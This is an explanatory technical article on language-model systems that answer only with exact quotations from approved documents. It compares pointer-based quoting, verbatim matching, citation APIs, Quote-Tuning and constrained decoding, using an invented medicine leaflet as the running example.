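# Language models that may answer only with exact quotations from approved documents

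## What does it mean for a language model to answer only by quoting?

A quote-only system answers questions by showing passages copied word for word from a fixed set of approved documents. The user asks a question in ordinary words, and a language model chooses the passages. The model's work on the question stays hidden, so the user sees only the passages and at most a few labels that people wrote in advance. The idea appeals most in fields such as medicine and law, where changing one word in a dose or a clause can do harm.

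Take an invented medicine leaflet of five sentences:

- S1 "Adults may take one tablet every six hours."
- S2 "People with kidney disease must not do so without asking a doctor."
- S3 "Most users report no side effects."
- S4 "A few develop a severe rash and must stop at once."
- S5 "Tablets keep for two years."

A woman with kidney disease asks whether she may take the tablets. According to S1 and S2 of the leaflet, read together, she must ask a doctor first.

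### Why a model with the right document can still misstate it

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. If the input contains the leaflet and the output so far is "Adults may take one tablet every", a good model will give "six" a very high probability and "four" and "eight" small ones.

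A language model generates a quotation token by token rather than copying it, so the result matches the original only if every token is right. If, for illustration, the right token has a probability of 99.9% at each step, a 13-token sentence comes out intact 98.7% of the time, and a 300-token extract only 74% of the time. Always choosing the most likely token removes the randomness, but the quotation will still contain an error if the most likely token is wrong at any step.

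A model also learns many facts during training, so it can answer without any document. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual way to tie the answer to a document. A retrieval program cuts the documents into chunks, finds those that best match the question, and puts them in the model's input along with the question. The model then writes the answer. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) says that RAG reduces invented statements but is not foolproof, since the model may still misinterpret the retrieved text. Invetech, a company that designs medical devices, attributes the weakness to the last step, where the model may change the source text before it reaches the user.

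Such errors include misreadings of the supplied text and false claims from outside it. The benchmark in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) scores each claim in an answer on whether it comes from the supplied text and, separately, on whether it is correct. With the leaflet, "one tablet every four hours" would be a misreading of S1, while "you can drink alcohol with it" would be an invention from outside the text. A claim from outside the leaflet can also be true and may help the user, for instance that the kidneys clear many drugs from the blood.

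In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models answer only from a supplied text when told to. They asked each question twice, once with a text that contained the answer and once with a near-copy that lacked the key information. The prompt told the model to answer only from the text or else say "I don't know". The study covered thirty-nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, counting a model with its "thinking" mode on separately from the same model with it off. Thirty-five were more prone to answer when the text was insufficient than to decline when it was sufficient. All thirty-nine sometimes gave the correct answer when the text no longer contained it, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to memory. The best model both answered correctly from the full text and declined on the altered one in only 64% of pairs.

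One part of the test, which bears directly on misstatement, used 791 questions, each with an original text and a version altered to contradict known facts. Qwen3.6-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave the text's answer about 90% of the time with the original and 54% with the altered version, the best result of all thirty-nine models. It declined to answer in 4% of the altered cases, so in roughly 42% it gave some answer other than the one in the text.

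Letting models reason before they answer, in text the user does not see, did not stop them from answering when the texts they were given were insufficient. Zhang and colleagues ran twelve Qwen models with and without this thinking mode, and ten of them answered on insufficient texts more often with it on. The rate rose from 28% to 57% for Qwen3.6-27B but fell from 32% to 17% for Qwen3.5-9B, so the effect depends on the model.

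By contrast, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) expected models to distort implausible input but found only a weak effect in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*. Their models turned short data records, some true and some falsified, into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian. On a five-point scale of faithfulness, the sentences scored 0.05 points lower when the records were falsified. The researchers also found that a poor choice of model as judge would have exaggerated the effect, and Zhang and colleagues relied on a model to sort their answers too. However, a quote-only system answers questions, and a model may already have its own answer to a question. Restating a record leaves less room for the model to draw on memory.

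Neither experiment covers the leading commercial models. Doroshenko reported in a March 2026 newsletter that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the top score, 76.17%, on FACTS Grounding, a test of whether answers stay within a supplied document. Newer models may do better, but a RAG system would still have no mechanism that rules the error out.

### Why "grounded" is too loose a word

Developers often describe an answer that agrees with its sources as "grounded". In *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) show that the word can cover quite different kinds of answer. They took a paragraph from the quarterly report of a fictional company, Acme Corporation, and asked four commercial systems what its revenue had been in the second quarter of 2025. One system gave only the figure, "$847.2 million". Another gave the phrase containing it, "Total revenue reached $847.2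 million". A third rounded the figure to "over $847 million", and the fourth rephrased the statement as "Revenue in Q2 2025 was US$ 847.2 million".

A checker that sorts answers into supported and unsupported would pass all four. But the rephrased answer treats "revenue" and "total revenue" as the same thing, which may not be what the user meant, and gives the reader no sign of this. Sarkar and colleagues want to replace the yes-or-no label with a taxonomy of support relations, including direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction, and support that depends on a further assumption. In their simplest example, the source reads "The cat sat on the mat". A system can quote it to answer what the cat sat on, but if asked whether an animal sat on the mat, it can answer "yes" only by assuming that a cat is an animal. The taxonomy is so far a workshop proposal that hasn't been tested on readers.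 Sarkar and colleagues concede that the assumption-based category could grow without limit, because almost any inference rests on some unstated premise.

A quote-only system can display only one of these relations, direct quotation. If the smallest unit it can quote is a sentence, it cannot show a figure alone and must show the whole sentence containing it. The other relations still affect which passage the system chooses. A system that shows the sentence on total revenue has treated it as an answer about revenue, but the user can see the word "total" and object. Quotation helps her less with a question like "Is Acme doing well?" The system has to decide whether growth figures, or a phrase like "strong performance", count as doing well, and she cannot see from the quotation alone which standard it applied.

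### The parts of a quote-only system

The complete design has three parts. The approved corpus is the fixed, versioned set of documents that the system may quote, divided into passages, usually sentences or paragraphs. The selector is the model, or part of a model, that picks the passages. The renderer is an ordinary program, without a language model, that checks the selection against the corpus and copies the chosen passages to the screen.

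*ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) presents a working system of the same name that is close to this pattern and was built for research papers in computational linguistics. The system's corpus consists of 114,475 papers from a public library, the ACL Anthology, as it stood in February 2026. A program converted the papers from PDF to plain text and put placeholders where figures and some formulas had been, so a quotation can match the corpus exactly and still lack something that was on the printed page. Approval determines only which documents the system may quote, and an approved document can be wrong or out of date.

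The selector can output pointers, such as "S1, S2", that identify passages without repeating their text. It can also abstain, which means selecting no passage because none answers the question well enough. A usable system needs this option, since a user may ask about alcohol, which the leaflet does not cover. In ACL-Verbatim the selector returns spans, continuous stretches of text that may be shorter or longer than a sentence. Recski and colleagues tried both large language models and a small model of 150 million parameters as selectors. The small model labels each token of a retrieved chunk as evidence or not. A system built on it has the corpus and the exact spans, but it lacks the private reasoning in the complete design because the small model produces none.

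In the complete design, the model may write whatever helps in its private reasoning, for example that this user has kidney disease, that S1 gives the dose, that under S2 she cannot have it for now, and that the shelf life is irrelevant. The displayed answer contains only passages and fixed labels. An error in the reasoning can therefore lead the model to choose the wrong passage, but it cannot change the passage's wording.

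The system can therefore produce only a limited number of answers. If the renderer always keeps the leaflet's order, five sentences allow 32 different answers, counting the empty one, and a pharmacist could read them all in an afternoon. Some of these answers are dangerous, such as S1 alone when shown to the woman with kidney disease.

The table sets out three ways in which a system might answer her.

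| Kind of answer | What she might see | Who wrote the words |
|---|---|---|
| Free answer | Yes, adults can take one tablet every six hours. With kidney disease it is sensible to mention it to your doctor. | The model |
| Mixed answer | Yes, the usual adult dose applies to you. The leaflet reads: "Adults may take one tablet every six hours." | The model, then the leaflet |
| Quote-only answer | From the leaflet: "Adults may take one tablet every six hours." "People with kidney disease must not do so without asking a doctor." | The leaflet, after a fixed label |

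The free answer presents a prohibition as a suggestion. The mixed answer includes an exact quotation but gives the wrong advice, and the quotation may well make that advice more convincing. The quote-only answer gives her the rule as the leaflet states it, but she has to work out that it applies to her and that "do so" refers to the previous sentence.

These are bad examples of the first two kinds, chosen to show what can go wrong. A capable model might well write "No, not until you have asked a doctor", which is shorter and plainer than anything in the leaflet. The reason to require quotations is that models sometimes write bad answers like these instead.

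### What sets it apart from similar designs

A search engine also shows extracts from existing documents. It ranks whatever matches the query, usually across pages that nobody has approved, and leaves the user to open and judge them. A quote-only system presents a few passages as the answer and abstains when it has none. The two differ in degree, and a search engine with a small, vetted index and a strict threshold for matches would be close to a quote-only system.

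An answer with citations is less like a quotation-only answer than it looks. The model writes every word and then attaches references, which are also generated text. Invetech warns that models can invent references and that users tend to trust citations that look authoritative.

Mixed answers, which combine exact quotations with the model's own writing, are the closest alternative to quote-only answers. Invetech's "deterministic quoting" produces them, showing exact quotations in blue boxes with the model's commentary around them. The difference between mixed and quote-only can be small. *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kovacs, Schmitt and Recski, 2025) describes a forerunner of ACL-Verbatim that answers questions about patients' records. One component picks out the relevant sentences from the clinical notes, a language model drafts a template for the question, and the system inserts the sentences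 word for word. Because the model writes the template, the answer is mixed by the definition used here. A template phrase such as "You can safely continue because" would affect how readers interpret the quotations after it. The same pipeline would be quote-only if people had written the templates beforehand and the system used the same ones for every question.

In the last arrangement, the model is only instructed to use its sources. Zhang and colleagues tested this arrangement, and their results show how far an instruction falls short of a guarantee. An instruction changes the probabilities of the tokens, so the model can still produce its own words, which a renderer would keep off the screen.

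### Ancestry

Answering by quotation is older than today's chat systems. In extractive question answering, a system is given a question and a text, and marks the part of the text that answers the question. The SQuAD dataset of 2016, from which Zhang and colleagues took some of their questions, uses paragraphs from Wikipedia for this task. Recski and colleagues note that newer datasets increasingly favour answers that the model writes itself. With Talk to Books, Google extended the extractive approach from a single text to more than 100,000 books. *Introducing Semantic Experiences with Talk to Books and Semantris* (Kurzweil and Bernstein, 2018) presents the program as a form of semantic search, which matches text by meaning instead of by keyword. The user typed a question or a statement, and the program searched every sentence in the books for the best responses. It had learned what a good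 response looks like from a billion conversation-like pairs of sentences. It did no private reasoning and judged each sentence by itself. Kurzweil and Bernstein warned that a sentence could match well and still be out of context, and that users might not see why the program had picked it.

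## How can a program guarantee that every displayed quotation is exact?

Telling a model to copy exactly usually works, and with the best models it nearly always does. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models on 222 clinical questions, with instructions to back every claim with a quotation from one of four medical guidelines. Gemini 3.8 Flash reproduced all 682 of its quotations character for character, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for only 45% of its 783. Even with no errors in 682 quotations, a model could still have a true error rate of about one in 230. The answers mixed quotations with the models' own words, and no renderer replaced the faulty quotations.

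Only an ordinary program can guarantee that a quotation is exact. Constrained decoding does this while the model writes, by blocking tokens that would make the quotation inexact. The two methods described here act after the model has finished. In the first, the model names a passage and the renderer copies it from the corpus. In the second, the model writes out a quotation and a program searches the corpus for it.

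### Copying the passage from a pointer

The first method is the deterministic quoting that Matt Yeung of Invetech described in 2024. His basic version modifies an ordinary RAG system and works as follows:

1. Because the system displays only whole chunks, Yeung prefers paragraphs to the page-long chunks common in RAG, and he puts the boundaries where a reader would expect them.
2. The program gives each chunk a unique reference, such as a document title followed by a chapter and section number.
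3. The program puts each retrieved chunk into the model's input between a pair of tags, headed by its reference.
4. The prompt tells the model to answer only from these chunks, to summarise the answer in plain English, and to quote whole chunks, with their references, between the same kind of tags.
5. Once the model has finished, a program extracts the tagged quotations. It keeps the references and throws away the model's wording.
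6. The program looks up each reference in its index of chunks. If the reference exists, the program inserts the stored text. If not, the model invented the reference, and the program treats the quotation as invalid.
7. The screen shows the stored text in a blue box, with the reference, a label explaining that no model produced the text, and a link to the source.

Suppose the model answers the question about the tablets with "S1: Adults may take one tablet every four hours." The program keeps only "S1" and displays the source sentence with that label, so the user reads "six hours". Since the program discards the model's wording, a system could ask for the reference alone, and the model would have less text to generate.

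The lookup catches references to chunks that do not exist, but not references to the wrong chunk. If the model chooses S2 in its reasoning but then writes S3, the woman with kidney disease reads that most users report no side effects. A renderer can reduce this risk by accepting only references to chunks that were in the model's input for that question, but this would not catch the error here, because S3 would have been in the input too.

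Yeung compared the method with a standard RAG system built from the software library LlamaIndex and ChatGPT 4. Invetech ran the comparison itself, on 60 questions from a dataset it has not published. Yeung calls the results preliminary and reports no independent check.

| Measure | Standard RAG | With deterministic quoting |
|---|---|---|
| Invented text inside the blue box | Not applicable | 0 |
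| Invented text outside the blue box | 12% | 2% |
| Quotation or data relevant | 90% | 92% |
| Question answered | 83% | 88% |

The count of zero misquotations follows from how the program works. A test of sixty questions could not have established that the program never misquotes, because a system that misquoted in one answer out of thirty would still have about a 13% chance of answering all sixty without misquoting. Two of the other differences are small. If the percentages count questions, relevance improved by one question and the number of questions answered rose from 50 to 53. The number of answers with invented text outside the box fell more sharply, from seven to one, but the lookup cannot have caused this because it does not change that text. The new prompt or the smaller chunks may have caused it. Yeung did not expect the method to improve these figures and wanted only to avoid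 making them worse.

To turn this design into a quote-only system, a developer would have the renderer delete everything outside the tags.

### Searching for a quotation the model has written

In the second method, the model writes the quotation in full, and a program checks whether it occurs in the source. The strictest check, exact matching, accepts a quotation only if the same characters occur in the source in one unbroken run. It never passes a misquotation, but it rejects many faithful quotations. In *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026), a model collected facts about plants and animals with a supporting quotation for each, and an exact search found 90.12% of 5.4 million quotations in the source text. Nearly half of the failures were quotations from a part of the database that the program had not searched. The database also stored a backslash before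 each quotation mark, so a passage containing a quotation mark could never match.

The model itself causes other failures. According to *TimeStampEval* (2025), even leading models may change "will not" to "won't" when asked for verbatim quotations from official records.

Programs usually handle differences in formatting by normalising both texts before comparing them. The program ignores capitalisation, reduces any run of spaces to one, and treats curly and straight quotation marks as the same character. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues allowed for differences like these, the share of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations that matched rose from 45% to 69%.

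Quotations are harder to find in PDF files than in most sources, because PDFs break sentences across lines and store superscripts as separate items. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Source-preserving alignment for robust evidence localization in scientific PDFs*, searched 1,020 chemistry papers for 18,580 quotations. A plain text search found 43.6% of them. Their program, which normalises the text and then tolerates some mismatched words, found about 92%. It records which piece of the page each normalised character came from and its position there, then uses these records to highlight the original characters of each match. Six evaluators from the researchers' laboratory judged the highlight fully correct for 91.9% of the quotations. The experiment tested only the search, since no model had to choose the quotations.

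The program must be able to trace a match back to the original text because normalising can change its meaning. For example, standard Unicode compatibility normalisation turns a superscript 5 into an ordinary 5, so "10⁵ units" becomes "105 units". That change is acceptable in text used only for searching, but it could endanger a patient who reads it.

Approximate matching also accepts quotations whose words differ from the source. In *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks*, Amar, Shapira and colleagues (2025) chose it because developers cannot add constrained decoding to models they reach only through a company's interface. They told models to select parts of documents and copy them unchanged, but the models sometimes dropped words, paraphrased or made things up. If an exact search (ignoring capitalization) fails, their program looks for the stretch of source text with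 the smallest edit distance from the quotation, which is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to make the two match. The distance may be at most 15% of the quotation's length and never more than ten tokens. If several stretches are equally close, the program takes the first, and if none is close enough, it discards the quotation.

Under this rule, "Adults may take one tablet every four hours." matches S1. The sentence has nine tokens, counting the full stop, so the rule allows one edit, which is enough to change "four" to "six". The method is safe only if the renderer then displays the source's wording. In that case the faulty quotation is used only to find S1, and the user reads the correct dose. If the renderer displays the model's wording instead, she reads "four hours" in a quotation that has passed a check.

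Some programs call these looser matches "exact" or "verified". *Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) uses a measure that labels a quotation "exact" when its similarity to a passage is at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The false dose scores about 0.92 against S1. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that judges whether research papers are new, also checks the model's quotations approximately. When the model finds that earlier work refutes a paper's novelty, the system withdraws that finding if the quotation behind it fails the check. An approximate score is sensible there because it helps to decide which of the model's conclusions to keep, and nobody has to rely on the wording.

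A model can also join genuine fragments into a single quotation. *GRACE* (2026), a dataset of questions about Canadian law, used Nvidia's Nemotron model to quote statutes. The model often joined the opening words of a provision to a later subparagraph and left out the text between them, which is normal practice when citing a statute. The checking program therefore had a separate category for quotations whose fragments all occur in the act, and accepted them. Accepting such quotations from the leaflet would be dangerous. "People with kidney disease" comes from S2 and "may take one tablet every six hours" comes from S1, and together they reverse the leaflet's advice. Marking the omission with an ellipsis is little better. Zhang, Chen and colleagues accept an ellipsis if the fragments occur in their original order, so "People with kidney disease must … do so without asking a doctor" would pass.

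A renderer avoids the problem by displaying only continuous spans and showing separate spans as separate quotations. It also has to print the whole span it finds. Liu and colleagues' program highlights only the matching words, which is fine on a page where the reader can see the rest. If a renderer printed only those words, the quotation could be missing a "not" that the model had dropped.

Searching requires the model to write more text than a pointer does, because it must write every quotation in full. But searching is less sensitive to small errors. A pointer with one wrong digit may lead to a different real passage, whereas a quotation with one wrong word usually still leads to the intended sentence.

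### Anthropic's Citations feature

Developers can also leave much of this work to a commercial service, such as *Citations*, a feature of Anthropic's API for its Claude models. According to its documentation, a developer sends documents along with a question. The service splits plain text and PDFs into sentences but leaves whole any blocks that the developer has prepared. Claude then writes an answer in pieces, each of which may carry one or more citations with the cited text and its location.

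The location is given as character positions for plain text, a range of pages for PDFs, and block numbers for prepared blocks. In the documentation's example, the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." and the second sentence has the location 20 to 36. Counting starts at 0, and the second number is the position just after the passage.

Claude writes its citations in a standard format, and the service converts them into cited text and locations. Developers do not pay for the cited text as output, as they would if Claude had written it out. According to Anthropic's documentation in May 2026, citations were "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". Anthropic also states in a guide with sample code that citations cannot point to documents or locations that the developer did not supply.

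A valid pointer leads to a real place in a document, but the text there may not support Claude's sentence, and some sentences may get no citation at all. According to the current documentation, developers who extract data this way should check that every field has a value and a citation, because the service guarantees neither. The launch post by Anthropic (2025) quotes a customer, the financial software company Endex, whose "source hallucinations and formatting issues" fell from 10% to 0%. The post does not describe how Endex counted them, and the figure combines two different problems.

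Answers produced with Anthropic's Citations API mix cited passages with Claude's own sentences. When the programmer Simon Willison tried the feature on one of his own articles, the cited passage said that 18 organisations had models ranking above the original GPT-4 on the Chatbot Arena Leaderboard. Claude's accompanying sentence mentioned the 18 organisations but omitted the leaderboard, which turned a result on one ranking into a general claim. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic’s new Citations API*, links the feature to Yeung's method and sees the visible quotation as a way for users to check the answer.

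A developer could build a quote-only system on this feature by discarding Claude's sentences and keeping the locations it cites. Prepared blocks suit this best because each approved passage can be its own block, and the developer's own renderer can use the block number to copy the passage from the corpus. PDFs suit it least because a page number doesn't identify which sentence Claude cited. The renderer would have to display the service's copy of the sentence unchecked or search for the sentence itself.

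### Training a model to quote more often

Another line of work changes the model itself. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, trained models to quote Wikipedia from memory, with no document in the input. They measured success with the QUIP-score, which for a text x and a corpus C is:

QUIP(x) = (number of 25-character sequences in x that occur in C) ÷ (number of 25-character sequences in x)

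The sequences overlap, starting at the first character, the second, and so on. S1 has 43 characters and therefore 19 sequences. If the leaflet is the corpus, S1 scores 100%. Replacing "six" with "four" gives the sentence 20 sequences, but only the first nine occur in the leaflet, so the score drops to 45%.

The training method, Quote-Tuning, needs no human judges. The model writes several answers to each question, and a program ranks them by QUIP-score. The program picks pairs of answers of similar length in which one quotes clearly more than the other, and a standard training procedure makes the model more likely to produce answers like the one that quotes more. On questions that people had typed into Google, the score of Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta, rose from 34.9% to 54.5%. Without this training, asking the model to answer from Wikipedia gave 36.2%, and choosing the highest-scoring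 of 32 answers gave 50.4%. Quote-Tuning also raised the score of the model's base version, which had not been tuned for chat, from 25.7% to 59.2% when it continued Wikipedia passages. The trained chat model also did better on a test of truthfulness and lost less than two points on each of four tests of general ability.

These are large improvements, but a score of 54.5% means that almost half the sequences in an answer have no match in the corpus. An answer can also score close to 100% and still contain a misquotation. One wrong digit in the middle of a 2,000-character answer affects only 25 of its 1,976 sequences, so the answer still scores 98.7%. Even a text that appears nowhere in the corpus can score 100%, because the model can switch from one sentence to another wherever the two share a run of 24 characters. The lookup program also uses a Bloom filter, a compact index that occasionally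 reports a sequence as present when it is not. Zhang, Marone and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not distinguish many short quotations from a few long ones, and they want future work to favour the long ones.

Training a model to copy accurately is still useful when a program checks its quotations. A renderer that searches for the model's quotations in the approved documents has to drop any it cannot find, and it drops fewer when the model copies more accurately.

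### What the guarantee covers, and what defeats it

With either method, a correct renderer can guarantee that every displayed quotation matches one continuous span of an approved document's stored text, character for character, whatever the model writes. This does not guarantee that the passage answers the question, or that the stored text is the same as the document that people approved.

Conversion errors are the most common reason that the stored text differs from the original document. When a program turns a PDF into plain text, it may read across two columns as if they were one, or insert a reference number into the middle of a sentence. The renderer will then copy the damaged sentence exactly. Someone therefore has to compare the converted text with the original before approving it, at least for passages where a lost minus sign or superscript would matter. Claude's Citations feature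 cannot cite scanned pages that have no text layer.

Tables cause more trouble than ordinary text, and Yeung lists them among the difficulties of his own method. A row such as "20 mg, 40 mg" can't be understood without the column headings, so a passage has to include them. Some developers let a model rewrite tables as text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues replaced every table and figure in their medical guidelines with a transcription by GPT-4o. An "exact" quotation from one of those tables copies GPT-4o's words, so if GPT-4o misread a dose, checking the quotation against the stored text would not reveal the error.

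The program may also fetch the wrong passage if the index uses titles as references, because two passages can share a title. Yeung points out that many documents contain a "Section 1: Introduction" and that two documents may have the same name. A safer system gives each passage an arbitrary number that it never reuses, and keeps the readable title as a separate label. Searching for a quotation's wording has the same weakness when a sentence occurs in several documents, because the wording alone does not show which of them the model was reading.

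Several versions of one document make this worse, since they share most of their text. Suppose the corpus also holds an older leaflet that allows one tablet every eight hours. If the model writes "four hours", the sentence in each leaflet is one edit away, and Amar and colleagues' rule would pick whichever comes first. The user might then see a real but withdrawn dose. One precaution is to remove old versions from the corpus, or to mark each passage with its version and have the renderer show only the current one.

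Character positions are especially fragile because they are valid only for the exact text that the model received. If someone adds "Note: " to the start of Anthropic's example document after the model has answered, positions 20 to 36 no longer contain "The sky is blue." but "reen. The sky is". A reader would notice that error, but not an edit from "six hours" to "ten hours", which leaves every position as it was even though the model chose the passage before the edit. A checksum, a short code computed from all the characters of a document, detects both changes. The system stores the checksum of the text that the model read, and the renderer displays nothing if the checksum of the document in the corpus no longer matches.

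## How can text generation itself be restricted to passages in the corpus?

Constrained decoding intervenes before the model adds each token. The model scores every token in its vocabulary as usual. A program then works out which tokens would keep the text inside the corpus, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

new probability of an allowed token = its old probability ÷ the total old probability of all allowed tokens

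Suppose the woman with kidney disease asks whether she may take the tablets, and the system may quote only whole sentences of the leaflet. The quotation must then start with the first word of one of the five sentences. With invented probabilities, the first step might look like this:

| First token | Before blocking | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 70% | 0% |
| Adults | 12% | 60% |
| People | 6% | 30% |
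| Most | 1% | 5% |
| A | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Tablets | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| All others | 10% | 0% |

If the program picks "Adults", the only token that can follow is "may", so its probability becomes 100%, however low it was before. The same happens at every later step, so the model cannot write "four hours" even if it gives "four" a higher probability than "six". The allowed outputs must also include an abstention, such as a fixed "no passage", or the model would have to answer every question with a quotation.

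Constrained decoding works with any model that writes token by token and with any way of picking the next token, according to *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (Geng et al., 2023). But it requires the model's probabilities at every step, and Geng and colleagues could not use it with OpenAI's models because their interface did not provide those probabilities.

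### GopherCite

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), Menick, Trebacz and colleagues applied constrained decoding to quotations. Their system, GopherCite, answers questions using Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, and documents from Google Search. The model first writes a claim in its own words, then the title of a document, then a quotation from that document to support the claim.

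The three parts form a single string with fixed punctuation. The claim is in angle brackets, the title in round brackets and the quotation in square brackets, with percent signs before, between and after them. For a question about Scooby-Doo, the claim is "A Great Dane dog.", the title is "Scooby-Doo", and the quotation is a sentence that lists the cartoon's characters.

The model must be free to choose its words in the claim but not in the title or the quotation, so the program has to know which part the model is writing. It keeps track with a finite-state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state when it meets a particular mark. GopherCite's machine has seven:

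| State | What the model may write next |
|---|---|
| Start | Anything |
| Within the claim | Anything |
| Claim ended | Only the mark that opens a title |
| Within the title | Only the exact title of a document in the input |
| Title ended | Only the mark that opens a quotation |
| Within the quotation | Only text from the documents in the input, or the mark that closes the quotation |
| Quotation ended | Anything, including a new claim |

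While the model is writing a quotation, the program blocks every token that would not continue an exact, unbroken passage from the input documents. Menick and colleagues write that this keeps quotations verbatim "from the claimed source". The rule in their appendix is looser, since it allows text from any document in the input, whatever title the model has just written. This made little difference when GopherCite answered questions, because its input contained one document at a time. A system that puts two versions of a leaflet in the same input would need to limit the quotation to the document whose title the model has written.

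Menick and colleagues found exact quotation hard to obtain when their model had only a few examples in its prompt to follow, especially for long passages, so they used constrained decoding to produce answers for training. They then trained the model on about 5,000 answers that human raters had approved. After that, it quoted perfectly about 75% of the time without constrained decoding. That figure is for a 2022 model after a very short course of training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested newer models and found both better and worse copying.

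GopherCite's constraint was a prototype and had gaps. When the researchers later trained the model to give answers people would prefer, they still had to penalise wrong titles, inexact quotations and quotations containing the system's own punctuation marks. A finished system should therefore keep a renderer that checks the result, even if the constraint is supposed to make errors impossible.

A quote-only version of GopherCite would keep the claim hidden as a short piece of reasoning and use an approved corpus instead of web pages.

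### Finding the allowed tokens in a large corpus

If the corpus contains only five sentences, a program can find the allowed next tokens by comparing the text generated so far with each sentence. A corpus of 100,000 documents needs an index, because the program repeats this search for every token.

The simplest index is a prefix tree, or trie, in which texts with the same beginning share a branch. The leaflet's tree has five branches at its root: "Adults", "People", "Most", "A" and "Tablets". If the corpus also holds the older leaflet that allows a tablet every eight hours, the two versions of S1 share a branch through "every", then split into "six" and "eight". To find the allowed tokens, the program follows the branch that matches the text so far and looks up what comes next. According to *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (Štulc and Drchal, 2026), GENRE, the system from *Autoregressive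 Entity Retrieval* (De Cao et al., 2021), uses such a tree to restrict a model to a stored list of names.

A tree of passages allows only quotations that start where a passage starts. To allow quotations to start at any token, the tree would need a branch from every position in every document to the end of that document. The branches for a single 1,000-token document would contain about 500,000 tokens if written out in full.

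An FM-index does the same job in far less space. In *Autoregressive Search Engines* (2022), Bevilacqua and colleagues used one to make sure that everything their model wrote occurred somewhere in a collection of documents. *MindRef* (2024) explains the index with the string CABAC, in which each letter can stand for a token. The program adds an end mark, here #, and writes down every rotation of the string, moving the first letter to the end each time. It then sorts the rotations alphabetically, with # before A:

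| Row | Sorted rotation | First letter | Last letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | #CABAC | # | C |
| 2 | ABAC#C | A | C |
| 3 | AC#CAB | A | B |
| 4 | BAC#CA | B | A |
| 5 | C#CABA | C | A |
| 6 | CABAC# | C | # |

Each row is a rotation, so its last letter is the one just before its first letter in the string. Constrained decoding needs the letter just after, which the program can get by indexing the text backwards. CABAC is the same in both directions, so this table already works for constrained decoding.

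Suppose the model has written A. Rows 2 and 3 start with A and end in C and B, so the model may continue only with C or B. If it writes C, the program has to find the row for "A, then C". It can do this because the second C in the last column of the sorted table and the second C in the first column are the same C in the string. The C at the end of row 2 is the second in its column, so the program goes to the second row that starts with C, which is row 6. That row ends in the end mark, so the quotation has to stop. This is correct because the only C that follows an A in CABAC is the last letter.

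The program needs only the first and last columns for this, and it can compress them. According to *Autoregressive Search Engines*, the index is usually much smaller than the uncompressed text and replaces it, since the program can reconstruct the text from the index. The time to list the possible next tokens depends on the size of the vocabulary, not the size of the corpus.

The index can also show which documents contain a phrase. *1-PAGER* (2023) uses this to narrow a search as the model writes. After "Ten", the model may add only tokens that follow "Ten" somewhere in the corpus. Once it has written "Ten Commandments" and starts another phrase, it may use only words from documents that contain "Ten Commandments".

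Letting quotations start and end anywhere is useful for finding documents but dangerous for text that a patient will read. With the leaflet, an FM-index would allow "do so without asking a doctor", a continuous part of S2 that reverses its meaning, while the tree of whole sentences would block it. A developer who wants an FM-index because it is small can also block such quotations by marking sentence boundaries in the indexed text and letting quotations start and end only there.

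Copying whole passages also makes it possible to run the model fewer times. Once the text so far fits only one passage, the remaining tokens are fixed. In the leaflet, this happens after the first word of the sentence. A simple program would still run the model once for each remaining token, but *SGLang* (2023) processes the whole forced stretch in one run. It was built for fixed formats such as the data fields of web forms, where forced stretches are common, but they are even longer in quotations.

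### Why blocking one token at a time can pick the wrong passage

The program blocks a token only if no passage continues with it. It doesn't account for how likely the model is to write the rest of a passage that does, and this can change which passage the system chooses.

Suppose the model starts its answer to the woman's question with "Adults" with probability 0.6 and with "People" with probability 0.4. After "Adults", it would usually continue "with kidney disease should ask a doctor first", which is good advice but isn't in the leaflet. It would complete S1 only 5% of the time, so the probability of S1 is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. After "People", it would complete S2 half the time, so the probability of S2 is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20.

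| | S1, the dose | S2, the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first token | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Probability of the whole sentence | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Chance with step-by-step blocking | 60% | 40% |
| Chance when comparing whole sentences | 13% | 87% |

With step-by-step blocking, the first token determines which sentence the system shows, because each later step has only one allowed token, whose probability rescaling raises to 100%. The system shows S1 60% of the time. The constraint replaces the warning the model was about to write with the standard dose. If the system compared the probabilities of the two whole sentences instead, it would show S2 in 0.20 ÷ 0.23 = 87% of cases.

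*AdapTrack* (2025) gives the general formula. For two allowed texts s and t, constrained decoding changes the ratio of their probabilities to:

P(s) ÷ P(t) × (allowed share along t) ÷ (allowed share along s)

The allowed share along a text is the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step, multiplied over all the steps. It is 0.05 for S1 and 0.5 for S2, so the ratio of S1 to S2 becomes (0.03 ÷ 0.20) × (0.5 ÷ 0.05) = 1.5, or 60 to 40. A passage gains more when the program has to block more along the way.

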